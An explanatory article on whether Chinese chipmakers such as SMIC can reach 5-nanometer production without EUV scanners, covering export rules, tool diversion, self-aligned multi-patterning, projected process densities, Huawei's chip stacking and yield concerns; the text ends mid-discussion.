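# Can Chinese chipmakers reach 5-nanometer production through large tool orders and diverted equipment?

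## Chip nodes, lithography machines and the export rules

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest and most advanced contract chipmaker. The United States and its allies restrict which machines it can buy. SMIC has never had an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which TSMC of Taiwan, the market leader, and Samsung of South Korea use to make chips of the 5-nanometer (5 nm) generation. Can SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers reach 5 nm without EUV by buying large numbers of permitted machines and obtaining some restricted ones?

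SMIC's best current process, N+3, belongs to the 7 nm class. Its transistor density is about level with that of TSMC's N6, a late 7 nm process, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). But Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, remains well behind its foreign rivals in efficiency.

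"Reaching" 5 nm can mean showing that the process is possible, making chips profitably, or supplying an AI industry. One working chip is enough to show that the process is possible. Making a profit also requires a decent yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work, and supplying an AI industry requires millions of chips. A process that is profitable for expensive phones may still produce far too few chips for data centers.

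### What a node name means

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a number of nanometers that shrinks with each generation. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip, but nothing on a 5 nm chip measures 5 nm, and two companies may give the same number to different processes. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which reported in 2025 on sales of chipmaking tools to China, treats the node as a rough gauge of a chip's sophistication.

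An outside laboratory can measure a chip's pitch and transistor density. Pitch is the distance from one line or transistor gate to the next identical one. Transistor density is expressed in millions of transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²), and the figure depends on the counting formula as well as the chip.

A tighter metal pitch does not guarantee higher density. According to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026), the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 sit closer together than those on Intel's much newer 18A process, yet N+3 trails 18A by 38 percent on density. *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu of a teardown by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which let it widen the wires on the front to simplify the process and improve yield. SMIC's tighter pitch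 is therefore very little indication of which company has the better process.

Transistor density is the better measure of a 5 nm process. According to figures in Huxiu, a process comparable to TSMC's N5 or Samsung's equivalent has about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, and SMIC would need roughly a fifth more density than its N+3 process offers to match that.

Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, takes a different approach by stacking logic units in layers within a single chip, according to People's Daily Online's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Stacking fits more transistors in the same area without shrinking them, so it can improve a chip without SMIC moving to a new node.

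### From bare wafer to chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. It builds many chips on the wafer at once, layer by layer, repeating much the same steps for most layers.

A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist, over the film. In the lithography step, a scanner shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern and projects a shrunken image of it onto the resist. A developing machine washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the resist is gone, leaving the pattern in the film. For the layers that form the transistors, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Inspection and measuring machines check for defects and for overlay, which is how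 accurately the new layer lines up with the one beneath. Then the fab starts again on the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of these cycles, and a mistake in a late cycle can ruin all the earlier work.

Five foreign companies, here called the toolmakers, sell most of this equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an estimate that they have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. ASML, of the Netherlands, has about 83 percent of the lithography market and is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Its rivals, Nikon and Canon, are relevant mainly to making older chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron, of Japan, compete in deposition and etching. Tokyo Electron also makes coating and developing machines. KLA, the third American company, specializes in inspection and measurement.

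A fab can, up to a point, make up for a weakness in one kind of machine by using more of the others. SMIC's whole approach depends on this for optical reasons.

### Why 5 nm is hard without EUV

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a higher value allows finer lines. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the mask, the shape of the illumination and the resist. Engineers try to lower k₁, but its physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

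An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, whereas in air it could not exceed 1. With a k₁ of 0.28, which is demanding but workable, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the pitch is about 80 nm. At the theoretical minimum k₁ of 0.25, the pitch would still be about 71 nm.

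An EUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors, and the standard version has a numerical aperture of only 0.33. The short wavelength more than makes up for the low aperture. At the same k₁ of 0.28, the pitch is 23 nm, and at a less demanding 0.4 it is about 33 nm.

The finest metal wires in a 5 nm-class chip have pitches near 30 nm, which EUV can print directly. The smallest pitch immersion DUV can print directly is more than two and a half times as large, and tuning can't close that gap.

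Multi-patterning can close this gap. It builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures, or uses extra deposition and etch steps to multiply the lines the scanner printed. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) halves the printed pitch from 80 nm to 40 nm, which is still too coarse for the 5 nm node. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) divides it by four, to 20 nm, which in theory is more than fine enough. SMIC already relies on SAQP because double patterning can't produce the tightest metal layer of its N+3 process, as Huxiu notes.

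By this formula, a fab that has only immersion scanners could still reach 5 nm, but the process would be much longer, with more chances to spoil each wafer. Deposition, etching and inspection tools do much of the extra work, which is why export rules that began with scanners have spread to those machines too.

ASML's advanced immersion models all use the same wavelength and numerical aperture. Newer models align layers more accurately and process more wafers per hour. A fab with an older model can still print an 80 nm pitch, but it will have more trouble achieving the accurate overlay that multi-patterning requires.

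### The rules, in order

The Dutch government requires ASML to get a license to export its EUV machines and, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to a Chinese customer, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story from September 2024.

On December 18, 2020, the US Commerce Department added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List, a list of organizations to which exports need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the department's export rules, set out the terms in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). Exporters would need a license for anything under US jurisdiction, but the bureau would presume to refuse only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. It would judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" kept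 many tools outside the presumption of refusal. For example, an etching machine good enough for 7 nm wafers can usually handle 28 nm wafers too, in which case it is not uniquely required for 7 nm chips.

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures on two toolmakers' license applications under this policy. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The bureau approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned without action. The other applied for 66 licenses up to September 2024, of which the bureau approved 39 and denied 5. The data did not specify the items, but the committee thinks they were very likely not advanced tools. The figures are good evidence that the policy was permissive, but they don't show that the bureau licensed equipment for SMIC's 7 nm lines.

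On October 7, 2022, the United States extended its export controls from one company to all of China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, the original rule controlled certain tools essential to advanced chips. It also imposed end-use controls, which apply to any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, whether or not the fab is named on a list. For logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), "advanced" means 16/14 nm and below. Americans also need a license to support such a fab, including by servicing machines already installed there.

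These rules did not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron in the same way as the American companies. After US diplomacy, the Netherlands and Japan introduced similar country-wide controls in 2023. That September, the Dutch government began requiring an export license for ASML's NXT:2000i immersion scanner and more advanced models, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML still had a license to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i during 2023, but the government revoked part of it around the turn of the year, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The company had already warned Chinese customers not to expect such machines from 2024 on.

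That left the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Washington restricted in the revised rule released on October 17, 2023 and effective a month later. Because the machines are Dutch, the bureau needed a basis for jurisdiction. In most cases, a foreign product falls outside US control if American content makes up less than 25 percent of its value. The bureau cut that threshold to zero for this group of scanners, so any American content brought them under its control. But the restriction covered only a limited number of advanced fabs, such as SMIC's 7 nm site, and other Chinese buyers could keep ordering the 1980i.

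On September 7, 2024, the Dutch government took over the licensing of these two models from the U.S. government. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. ASML could sell the machines with a license, and a year later the House committee still counted them among those closed only to certain Chinese companies.

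| ASML machine | Who in China cannot buy it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Everyone | Dutch license, never granted for China |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | Everyone, in practice since 2024 | Dutch license since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Certain advanced fabs | US license under the October 2023 rule; Dutch license since September 7, 2024 |

The American rules of December 2, 2024 restricted more types of equipment, many of them with the stated aim of making multi-patterning harder, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The rules also lengthened the list of tools barred from particular fabs, added 140 organizations to the Entity List, and restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

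It went further for sixteen organizations at the center of the Huawei and SMIC network, applying a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with the help of American technology. Under the new version, a foreign tool can fall under US jurisdiction because it contains a single chip made on American equipment. CSIS points out that, in theory, every chipmaking tool in the world could meet that condition. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, adds in *Slaying Self-Reliance* that several SMIC companies now face a presumption of denial, so the lenient terms of 2020 no longer apply to them.

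The bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the rules' new reach on the understanding that they would apply equivalent controls themselves. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, which also produce tools or parts.

In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended that rule within weeks. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The newest chip rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers AI chips, overseas data centers and foundries' checks on their customers. Its summary lists no changes for chipmaking tools.

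### Three classes of tool, and what diversion means

Taken together, the rules sort chipmaking tools into three legal classes.

Country-wide controls bar sales of some tools to any buyer in China. They cover EUV scanners, immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i up, and, on the American side, more than three dozen kinds of tool that the House Select Committee on the CCP describes as used only for advanced production. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend the controls to more tools.

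A much larger group of tools, including the NXT:1980i, is off limits only to certain fabs, either because the fabs are on the Entity List or because they make advanced chips. Most of these tools are node-agnostic, meaning they are useful for both old and advanced chips. SemiAnalysis, in a passage that CSIS quotes, argued that most deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools for 7 nm and even 5 nm could plausibly work in a 28 nm fab. If that is right, a buyer who wants such a tool for advanced chips can plausibly claim it is for older ones, and an exporter cannot easily tell from the order alone whether the claim is true.

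The remaining tools, mostly for older generations of chips, are free: an ordinary Chinese fab can import them without a license.

The class of a tool also depends on who sells it. An American company needs a license to sell almost anything to SMIC, while a Japanese or Dutch company often needs none for a similar machine. Sales in 2024 reflect this difference. By the House Select Committee on the CCP's count, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list, while Tokyo Electron alone sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The committee says it does not allege that any of them broke the law.

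Diversion means moving a tool to a user or a use for which its export was not allowed. For a tool under country-wide control, that means bringing it into China without permission, and smuggling in an EUV scanner would be conspicuous. Node-agnostic tools are far easier to divert because they can enter China legally. A fab that makes 28 nm chips can import an etching machine, then pass it to an advanced fab or quietly use it to make 7 nm chips itself. Moving an otherwise uncontrolled tool can also count as diversion if the tool is American and the new owner is on the Entity List, since transfers inside China need a license too.

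When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on its 2022 rule, one respondent warned that Chinese foundries could resell all or part of a production line after delivery. The bureau replied in its 2023 rule that such transfers already required permission, that exporters typically had staff on site, and that Chinese import certificates helped officials spot diversion. This is not very reassuring, because the people diverting the tools would be the ones expected to ask for permission. By December 2024 the bureau was also warning exporters about fabs that are "physically connected" to an advanced one. Rhodium Group describes a fab nominally for older chips that stands right beside an advanced fab and is joined to it by a "wafer bridge", so that wafers can move between the two while the tools stay at the address on the license.

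Many troubling purchases involve no diversion. SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the House committee ties to Huawei, could legally buy American tools without deception or an entity-based license until the Commerce Department added them to the Entity List in December 2024. Moving those tools to an advanced production line afterward, however, would be diversion.

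## The view that China can reach 5 nanometers without EUV machines

Burn Lin probably has the best credentials of anyone who holds this view. He was the first to propose immersion lithography, the technique used in the scanners SMIC depends on, and he championed it as a vice president at TSMC. In October 2023, soon after Huawei unveiled a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, Lin said in an interview that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the ASML machines it was already running (Taipei Times, 2023). He thought the United States could not completely stop Chinese chip technology from improving and should concentrate on keeping its lead in chip design. Because his claim was about machines SMIC already had, a ban on new sales would not refute it. He also predicted that the cost would be very high, according to Asia Times.

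Dan Hutcheson, vice-chairman of the research firm TechInsights, took a similar view in March 2024. In a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, he said quadruple patterning was good enough for China to make 5 nm chips, but that China would still need EUV in the long run. Lin and Hutcheson claim only that older scanners can reach 5 nm, not that they do the job as well as EUV scanners.

### How one printed line becomes four

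Self-aligned patterning uses thin films to add lines between the printed ones. Starting from an 80 nm printed pitch, it works like this:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch. The fab etches them into a sacrificial layer and trims each line to a width of 30 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film 10 nm thick, including the sides of the mandrels.
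3. An etching machine cuts straight down. This clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor between them, but leaves the film standing against their sides. These thin upright walls are the spacers.
4. A different etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two spacers, so the pitch is now 40 nm. SADP stops here.
5. For SAQP, the fab uses the spacers as a new set of mandrels. It adds another 10 nm film, cuts straight down again and removes the first spacers. The pitch is now 20 nm.
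6. The scanner prints cut patterns from separate masks to divide the lines into useful lengths, and the fab etches the finished pattern into the chip.

This works only if the widths are right. The two spacers on a 30 nm mandrel have their centers 40 nm apart, and the next spacer is another 40 nm away. If the mandrel is 2 nm too wide, those distances become 42 nm and 38 nm. After the second round, the spacings repeat in the order 20, 22, 20 and 18 nm, an unevenness engineers call pitch walking.

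*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes an experiment that divided the pitch of a 90 nm immersion pattern by four to make fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form a transistor's channel. Pitch walking averaged just 0.5 nm. Variation in width along each line fell from 4.2 nm after lithography to 1.2 nm after SAQP. Edge roughness fell less, from 2.9 nm to 2.2 nm, because both sides of a spacer follow the same uneven mandrel, so the finished lines are even in width but slightly wavy.

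The researchers were aiming at 7 nm and 5 nm chips and considered EUV expensive and not fully ready for production. Making 5 nm transistors with immersion scanners was a fairly ordinary research goal well before it became a way around export controls.

SMIC's N+3 process uses SAQP at a looser pitch. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the SemiAnalysis teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, reports that the finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. With SAQP, the scanner only has to print mandrels at four times that pitch, or 130 nm, which is easy for an immersion machine. Double patterning would need a printed pitch of 65 nm, which is below the scanner's limit.

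### Why the cuts are harder than the lines

The older way to get finer lines is to repeat lithography and etching. A fab prints every second line at an 80 nm pitch and etches it, then shifts the pattern by 40 nm and does the same for the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up with the first. If it lands 3 nm off, the gaps between line centers alternate between 43 nm and 37 nm. Reaching a 20 nm pitch this way would take four exposures, each with its own alignment error.

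SAQP sets the position of all the lines with one exposure. The spacing then depends on mandrel width and film thickness, which a fab can control much more tightly than the alignment of one exposure with the next. Siemens EDA's *Comparing multi-patterning at 5nm*, a technical paper produced with the Belgian research institute imec, cites these alignment problems as the reason self-aligned methods became necessary at advanced nodes, with or without EUV.

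This is why the poorer overlay of older scanners is less of a handicap than one might expect. But the advantage applies only to the lines. Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, and a working chip needs separate wires that start and stop in particular places, so chipmakers have to cut the loops. Each set of cuts needs a new exposure, which the scanner has to align with the existing lines.

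For 10 nm lines at a 20 nm pitch, a 20 nm wide cut meant to remove one line can be off-center by up to 5 nm in either direction. Beyond that, it leaves part of the line behind and cuts into the neighboring one. The 5 nm also has to cover errors in the cut's size. Vias, the vertical connections between metal layers, raise a similar problem because each has to meet the right wires above and below.

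Some versions of SAQP partly solve this problem by making neighboring lines from different materials. The fab can then choose an etch that removes one material and spares the other, so a cut can spill over onto the next line without damaging it. However, this approach restricts chip layout. Tech Design Forum's *The road to 7nm sees patterning multiply* notes that self-aligned methods suffer less from overlay errors, but that their design rules are a problem for layers that don't suit simple parallel lines. Fins suit simple parallel lines very well, so the good results on fins are only weak evidence of how well these methods work for wiring.

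In a paper at the 2023 CSTIC conference, a Shanghai-based group set out to show how a whole 5 nm chip could be made without EUV. Its design had a metal pitch of about 30 nm and a gate pitch of about 50 nm. In *CSTIC 2023*, a forum post about the paper, Chen wrote that some layers needed as many as six masks and estimated that the multi-patterned layers alone would take around 80. The group's main concerns were the size and overlay of some short features. Line cuts caused the most difficulty, and they are the part of the process that self-alignment helps least.

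### What Intel, TSMC and the patents add

Chipmakers have used these methods in mass production before. TSMC's original 7 nm process relied on DUV alone. Ahmad and Wagner point out that TSMC first used EUV in N7+, a later version of its 7 nm generation. Intel went further and used SAQP for its 10 nm process, also without EUV. Despite its name, that process is comparable to other companies' 7 nm processes. Its gate pitch was about 54 nm, the same as SemiAnalysis projects for SMIC's next process.

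Intel is a mixed precedent, though. It got the process working, but Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV* reports that the company stumbled when it first tried to use SAQP in volume production. Intel could also buy the best scanners, etching machines and inspection tools on the market, while SMIC has to solve similar problems with a more restricted set of machines. TSMC used EUV for 5 nm, so its experience is a precedent for SMIC's current position rather than for its next step.

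SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, received a patent in late 2023 for a method that uses DUV machines to meet some of the technical thresholds of 5 nm chips, TechCentral reported. A Huawei patent application for a quadruple-patterning method became public in March 2024.

In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, chentfred explains that the SiCarrier method is a variation on SAQP. In ordinary SAQP, the fab forms both sets of spacers and cuts the lines afterward. SiCarrier cuts the first spacers before adding the second film. It then fills the remaining trenches with another material and uses a third mask to mark where those lines should break. For wires at a 28 nm pitch, which is fine enough for a 5 nm chip, the method could need only three masks.

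Using three masks instead of six is a big improvement, and it strengthens the argument for DUV. A single EUV exposure also has difficulty at a 28 nm pitch, so an EUV fab may need several masks for the same layer. EUV's advantage is then smaller than comparing one EUV exposure with a long DUV sequence suggests. But three masks are enough only if line breaks are far enough apart, and chip designers can't always arrange that without wasting space.

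In October 2024, SMIC filed a patent application for its own version, which combines SAQP in some zones of a chip with repeated litho-etch steps in others. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes the method in detail. The SAQP zones could have a pitch as fine as 24 nm. Wires in the other zones would have a pitch of 38 nm or more but could vary more in width and spacing. By sharing masks between the two kinds of zone, SMIC could pattern the layer with five masks in total, about as many as the SAQP zones might need by themselves.

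These filings show that Chinese engineers are working on the right problems, particularly the cuts. They provide little evidence about whether a fab can run the methods on thousands of wafers a month. A patent doesn't require a yield figure, and a company can describe a 24 nm pitch in an application long before it can make phone chips at that pitch.

### The projected N+4 process

Ahmad and Wagner make the most concrete case for 5 nm. They use a teardown of SMIC's N+3 process to project what SMIC could still shrink, and they call the result N+4. SMIC has not announced a product by that name.

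Designers build logic out of standard cells, small blocks of transistors that sit side by side in rows of fixed height. A fab can fit more cells on a chip by making the rows shorter or by moving the transistor gates closer together, but the wires have to shrink as well. These wires sit in metal layers numbered upward from M0, which carries short connections inside each cell. M1 runs at right angles to M0, and M2 carries signals between cells.

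Most of the gain in N+4 would come from shorter cells. N+3 has five M0 signal wires between the power lines of each cell, and N+4 would have four. Removing one wire at a 32.5 nm pitch would reduce the cell height from 228 nm to about 196 nm, close to the 198 nm that Ahmad and Wagner project. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would also need to cut the insulating gap between the two types of transistor from two grid units to one. Intel made this change in Intel 4 and TSMC in its N3 family, but both had EUV by then.

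A shorter cell has less room for M2 tracks, so SMIC would have to tighten the M2 pitch from 40 nm to about 35 nm to keep the same number. It would also reduce the gate pitch from 57 nm to 54 nm. N+3 has three M1 wires for every two gates, so if SMIC kept that ratio, the M1 pitch would fall from 38 nm to 36 nm.

| | N+3 | Projected N+4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm |
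| M1 pitch | 38 nm, SADP | 36 nm, probably SAQP |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm, SADP | about 35 nm, SAQP |
| Transistor density | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 137.8 MTr/mm² |

A few nanometers make a large difference to M1 and M2 because both layers are near the limit of double patterning. SADP can halve the scanner's minimum pitch of about 71.5 nm, so the finest pitch it can reach is roughly 35.7 nm. An M2 pitch of 35 nm would be just below that limit, and an M1 pitch of 36 nm would be above it by only a fraction of a nanometer, which leaves a fab too little room for error. SMIC could avoid SAQP on M1 by using one wire per gate, at a 54 nm pitch, but designers would then have fewer paths for their wiring.

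The density figure follows from the dimensions. Cell height multiplied by gate pitch is 12,996 nm² on N+3 and 10,692 nm² on N+4, about 18 percent less. Fitting the same transistors into the smaller area raises density from 113.4 to 137.8 MTr/mm² (113.4 × 12,996 / 10,692), which would match TSMC's N5. Ahmad and Wagner's formula weights two common types of cell, a simple logic gate and a storage element, at 60 and 40 percent.

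This calculation assumes that no cell needs to be wider. If the wiring gets too crowded, designers may have to widen some cells or leave gaps between them, and a real chip would gain less than 22 percent. Switching M1 to the looser pitch makes this more likely, so the easier version of N+4 may be less dense than the headline figure.

### Do the difficulties add up?

SMIC has recently made a jump of about this size. From N+2 to N+3, it reduced the cell height from 252 nm to 228 nm and the gate pitch by 9.5 percent, increasing density by about 22 percent. The jump to N+4 would be nearly the same size. Anyone who doubts that SMIC can make it needs a reason to think it is harder than the previous one.

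Ahmad and Wagner write that "the difficulty is cumulative." They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to be harder, slower and more expensive than the move from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. SMIC has already used several of the easier ways to save space. N+3 has only two fins per transistor, puts the gate contact directly over the transistor's active part and leaves a single break between neighboring cells.

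The difficulty of making the wiring also rises faster than density. On N+2, the M0 layer had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce. N+3 required self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) for M0, and N+4 would require it for M2 too, and probably M1. Each of these layers needs its own fine cuts, and the vias between them must connect one dense layer to another. An alignment error that would be harmless between two looser layers can break a connection between two dense ones.

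Suppose SMIC has a 90 percent chance of getting each of the five changes ready on schedule: fewer M0 wires, a narrower insulating gap, a tighter M2, a tighter M1 and a tighter gate pitch. If the chances are independent, SMIC has about a 59 percent chance of getting all five ready on time. The 90 percent figure is invented, and the changes aren't really independent. They all use up the same alignment margin, which makes them harder to combine. But what SMIC learned about SAQP on M0 should help it with M1 and M2, and missing the schedule would often mean a delay rather than a permanent failure.

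This argument is good evidence against a quick or easy move to 5 nm, but much weaker evidence that SMIC can't get there at all, since nothing on the list is physically impossible with an immersion scanner. There is a separate dispute over how many working chips such a process would produce, and at what price.

In a memo cited by TechCentral, Citigroup analysts expected China's reliance on SAQP to increase its need for etching machines. A company using SAQP therefore has good reason to order many of these machines, even when it can't get better scanners.

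### Wiring on the back of the wafer

Ahmad and Wagner also sketch an N+5, which would reach 163.6 MTr/mm². The gate pitch would shrink only from 54 nm to 53 nm. The gain would come from reducing the cell height from 198 nm to 170 nm by moving power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer.

As on Intel's 18A, this would allow the wires on the front to be spaced farther apart. The M0 pitch could widen to about 34 nm, and the M2 and M4 pitches could be even wider. M0 would still need SAQP, but the demands on the scanner would stop rising with each new process.

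SMIC would instead have the new problems of thinning the wafer from behind to expose the contacts, aligning new patterns with transistors on the other side and then building metal layers on the back. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+5 to get close to the density of 18A's high-performance cells at a much greater cost. N+5 suggests how far DUV might go, but it is considerably more speculative than N+4 because it builds on a process that SMIC hasn't yet shown.

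### LogicFolding and the density of stacked chips

Huawei can use stacking before N+4 is ready, and already does in the Kirin 9050 Pro. In May 2026, He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented a plan to focus on shortening the time signals take to travel, mainly through a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to have a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

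LogicFolding splits a circuit between two pieces of silicon, called dies, and bonds them face to face with very small copper connections. A signal that would have crossed a long stretch of one die can go straight up or down to the other. Long wires cause much of the delay and energy use in a modern processor, so shortening them can make a chip faster or more efficient without better transistors.

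The bonding has to be precise, though much less so than lithography. Huawei wants the connections less than 2 micrometers apart, with an alignment error below 0.5 micrometers (500 nm), according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. That limit is a hundred times the 5 nm drift in the earlier example of a cut. Relying on bonding instead of finer lithography is therefore attractive for a company with good packaging machines and restricted access to scanners.

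The Kirin 9050 Pro, the first chip to use the technique, consists of two dies of about 120.65 mm² each, according to images by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights reported in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei says the chip has more than 50 million bonds, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). Spread evenly over one die, they would be about 1.6 micrometers apart, which fits Huawei's target.

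It's less clear how much logic Huawei has stacked. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an upper die with most of the computing circuits, apparently made on N+3, and a lower die with cache memory and input and output circuits, apparently made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. The main blocks span both dies, with a processor core's cache directly beneath the circuits that use it. But Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) questions how much of the logic is stacked, because the lower die is mostly cache and input and output circuits. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate die, although Huawei's connections are much denser.

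This may explain why experts seem to disagree. Andrew Kahng, a chip scientist at the University of California San Diego, considers Huawei's plan viable, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. chip scientist says Huawei's plan to make advanced node chips*. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026), Hutcheson wrote of the May presentation that "there's little new here." Both can be right, because Huawei could benefit from techniques that aren't new.

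Huawei's paper gives a transistor density of 155 MTr/mm² for the earlier Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 MTr/mm² for the stacked chip, according to TrendForce. Both figures exceed the 138 MTr/mm² of a 5 nm process, but the comparison is wrong for two reasons.

Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for the process that Huawei used in the Kirin 9030 Pro, so Huawei's figure of 155 million clearly comes from a different formula. For the two-die chip, Huawei counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Its 238 million transistors per square millimeter therefore average 119 million per die, less than the 155 million that Huawei gives for its older single-die chip. The use of N+2 for the lower die probably accounts for some of this difference. According to Bùi, the vertical connections through that die also take up about 8 percent of its usable area.

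Density per package matters to a phone maker because circuit board space is limited, but it doesn't measure how finely SMIC can make transistors. Other companies can stack dies too, and their dies are better. Using Huawei's method, Ahmad and Wagner calculate a theoretical 460.2 MTr/mm² for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that combines TSMC's N2 and N3P processes. They put Huawei's target for 2031 at 295 MTr/mm², and think even that would require a third layer of logic, some use of EUV or a large improvement in SMIC's DUV process.

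Stacking also uses a lot of silicon. The two dies in a Kirin 9050 Pro total about 241 mm², compared with 122 mm² for the earlier Kirin 9030S. Huawei has so far put the chip only in its most expensive phones. It is in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which starts at 9,499 yuan, while the cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use other Kirin chips, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. If Huawei extends LogicFolding to its AI processors, each will need two advanced dies instead of the one in a conventional design of the same footprint, and SMIC will have to process more wafers.

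## The view that this route stops short of a usable 5-nanometer process

Most skeptics accept that an immersion scanner can make 5 nm patterns, but they doubt that SMIC could run such a process on thousands of wafers a month and get enough working chips from each one. TechInsights, whose vice-chairman thought quadruple patterning was good enough for 5 nm, has given one of the clearest warnings. After a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy predicted "significant yield challenges" for N+3, mainly because of its tightly spaced wires, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. N+3 is easier to make than 5 nm, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes already on the market.

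*EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's scanners, doubts that low-yield multi-patterning can work commercially in the long term. Zeiss also thinks advanced packaging can't fully replace EUV, according to *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026). Zeiss earns money from EUV, so it isn't neutral. But the experts in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also think further advances are unlikely to be profitable, though they accept that China has stretched DUV close to the 5 nm class.

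In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, expects the chips China makes with its current tools to become obsolete over time. That may well be true, but an obsolete chip can still be useful to a buyer who can't get a better one.

### How extra steps add up

A SemiWiki post that reproduces a Korean news report says DUV needs at least four exposures where EUV needs one or two. Each exposure also requires its own supporting steps. Losses compound across these steps, so small differences in process control at each one determine whether the whole process is usable. Suppose the DUV route adds 40 steps in total, and each leaves 99.5 percent of the chips unharmed. The fab would lose nearly a fifth of its chips, because 0.995 to the 40th power is about 0.82. At 99.9 percent per step it would lose only 4 percent, and at 99 percent it would lose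 a third.

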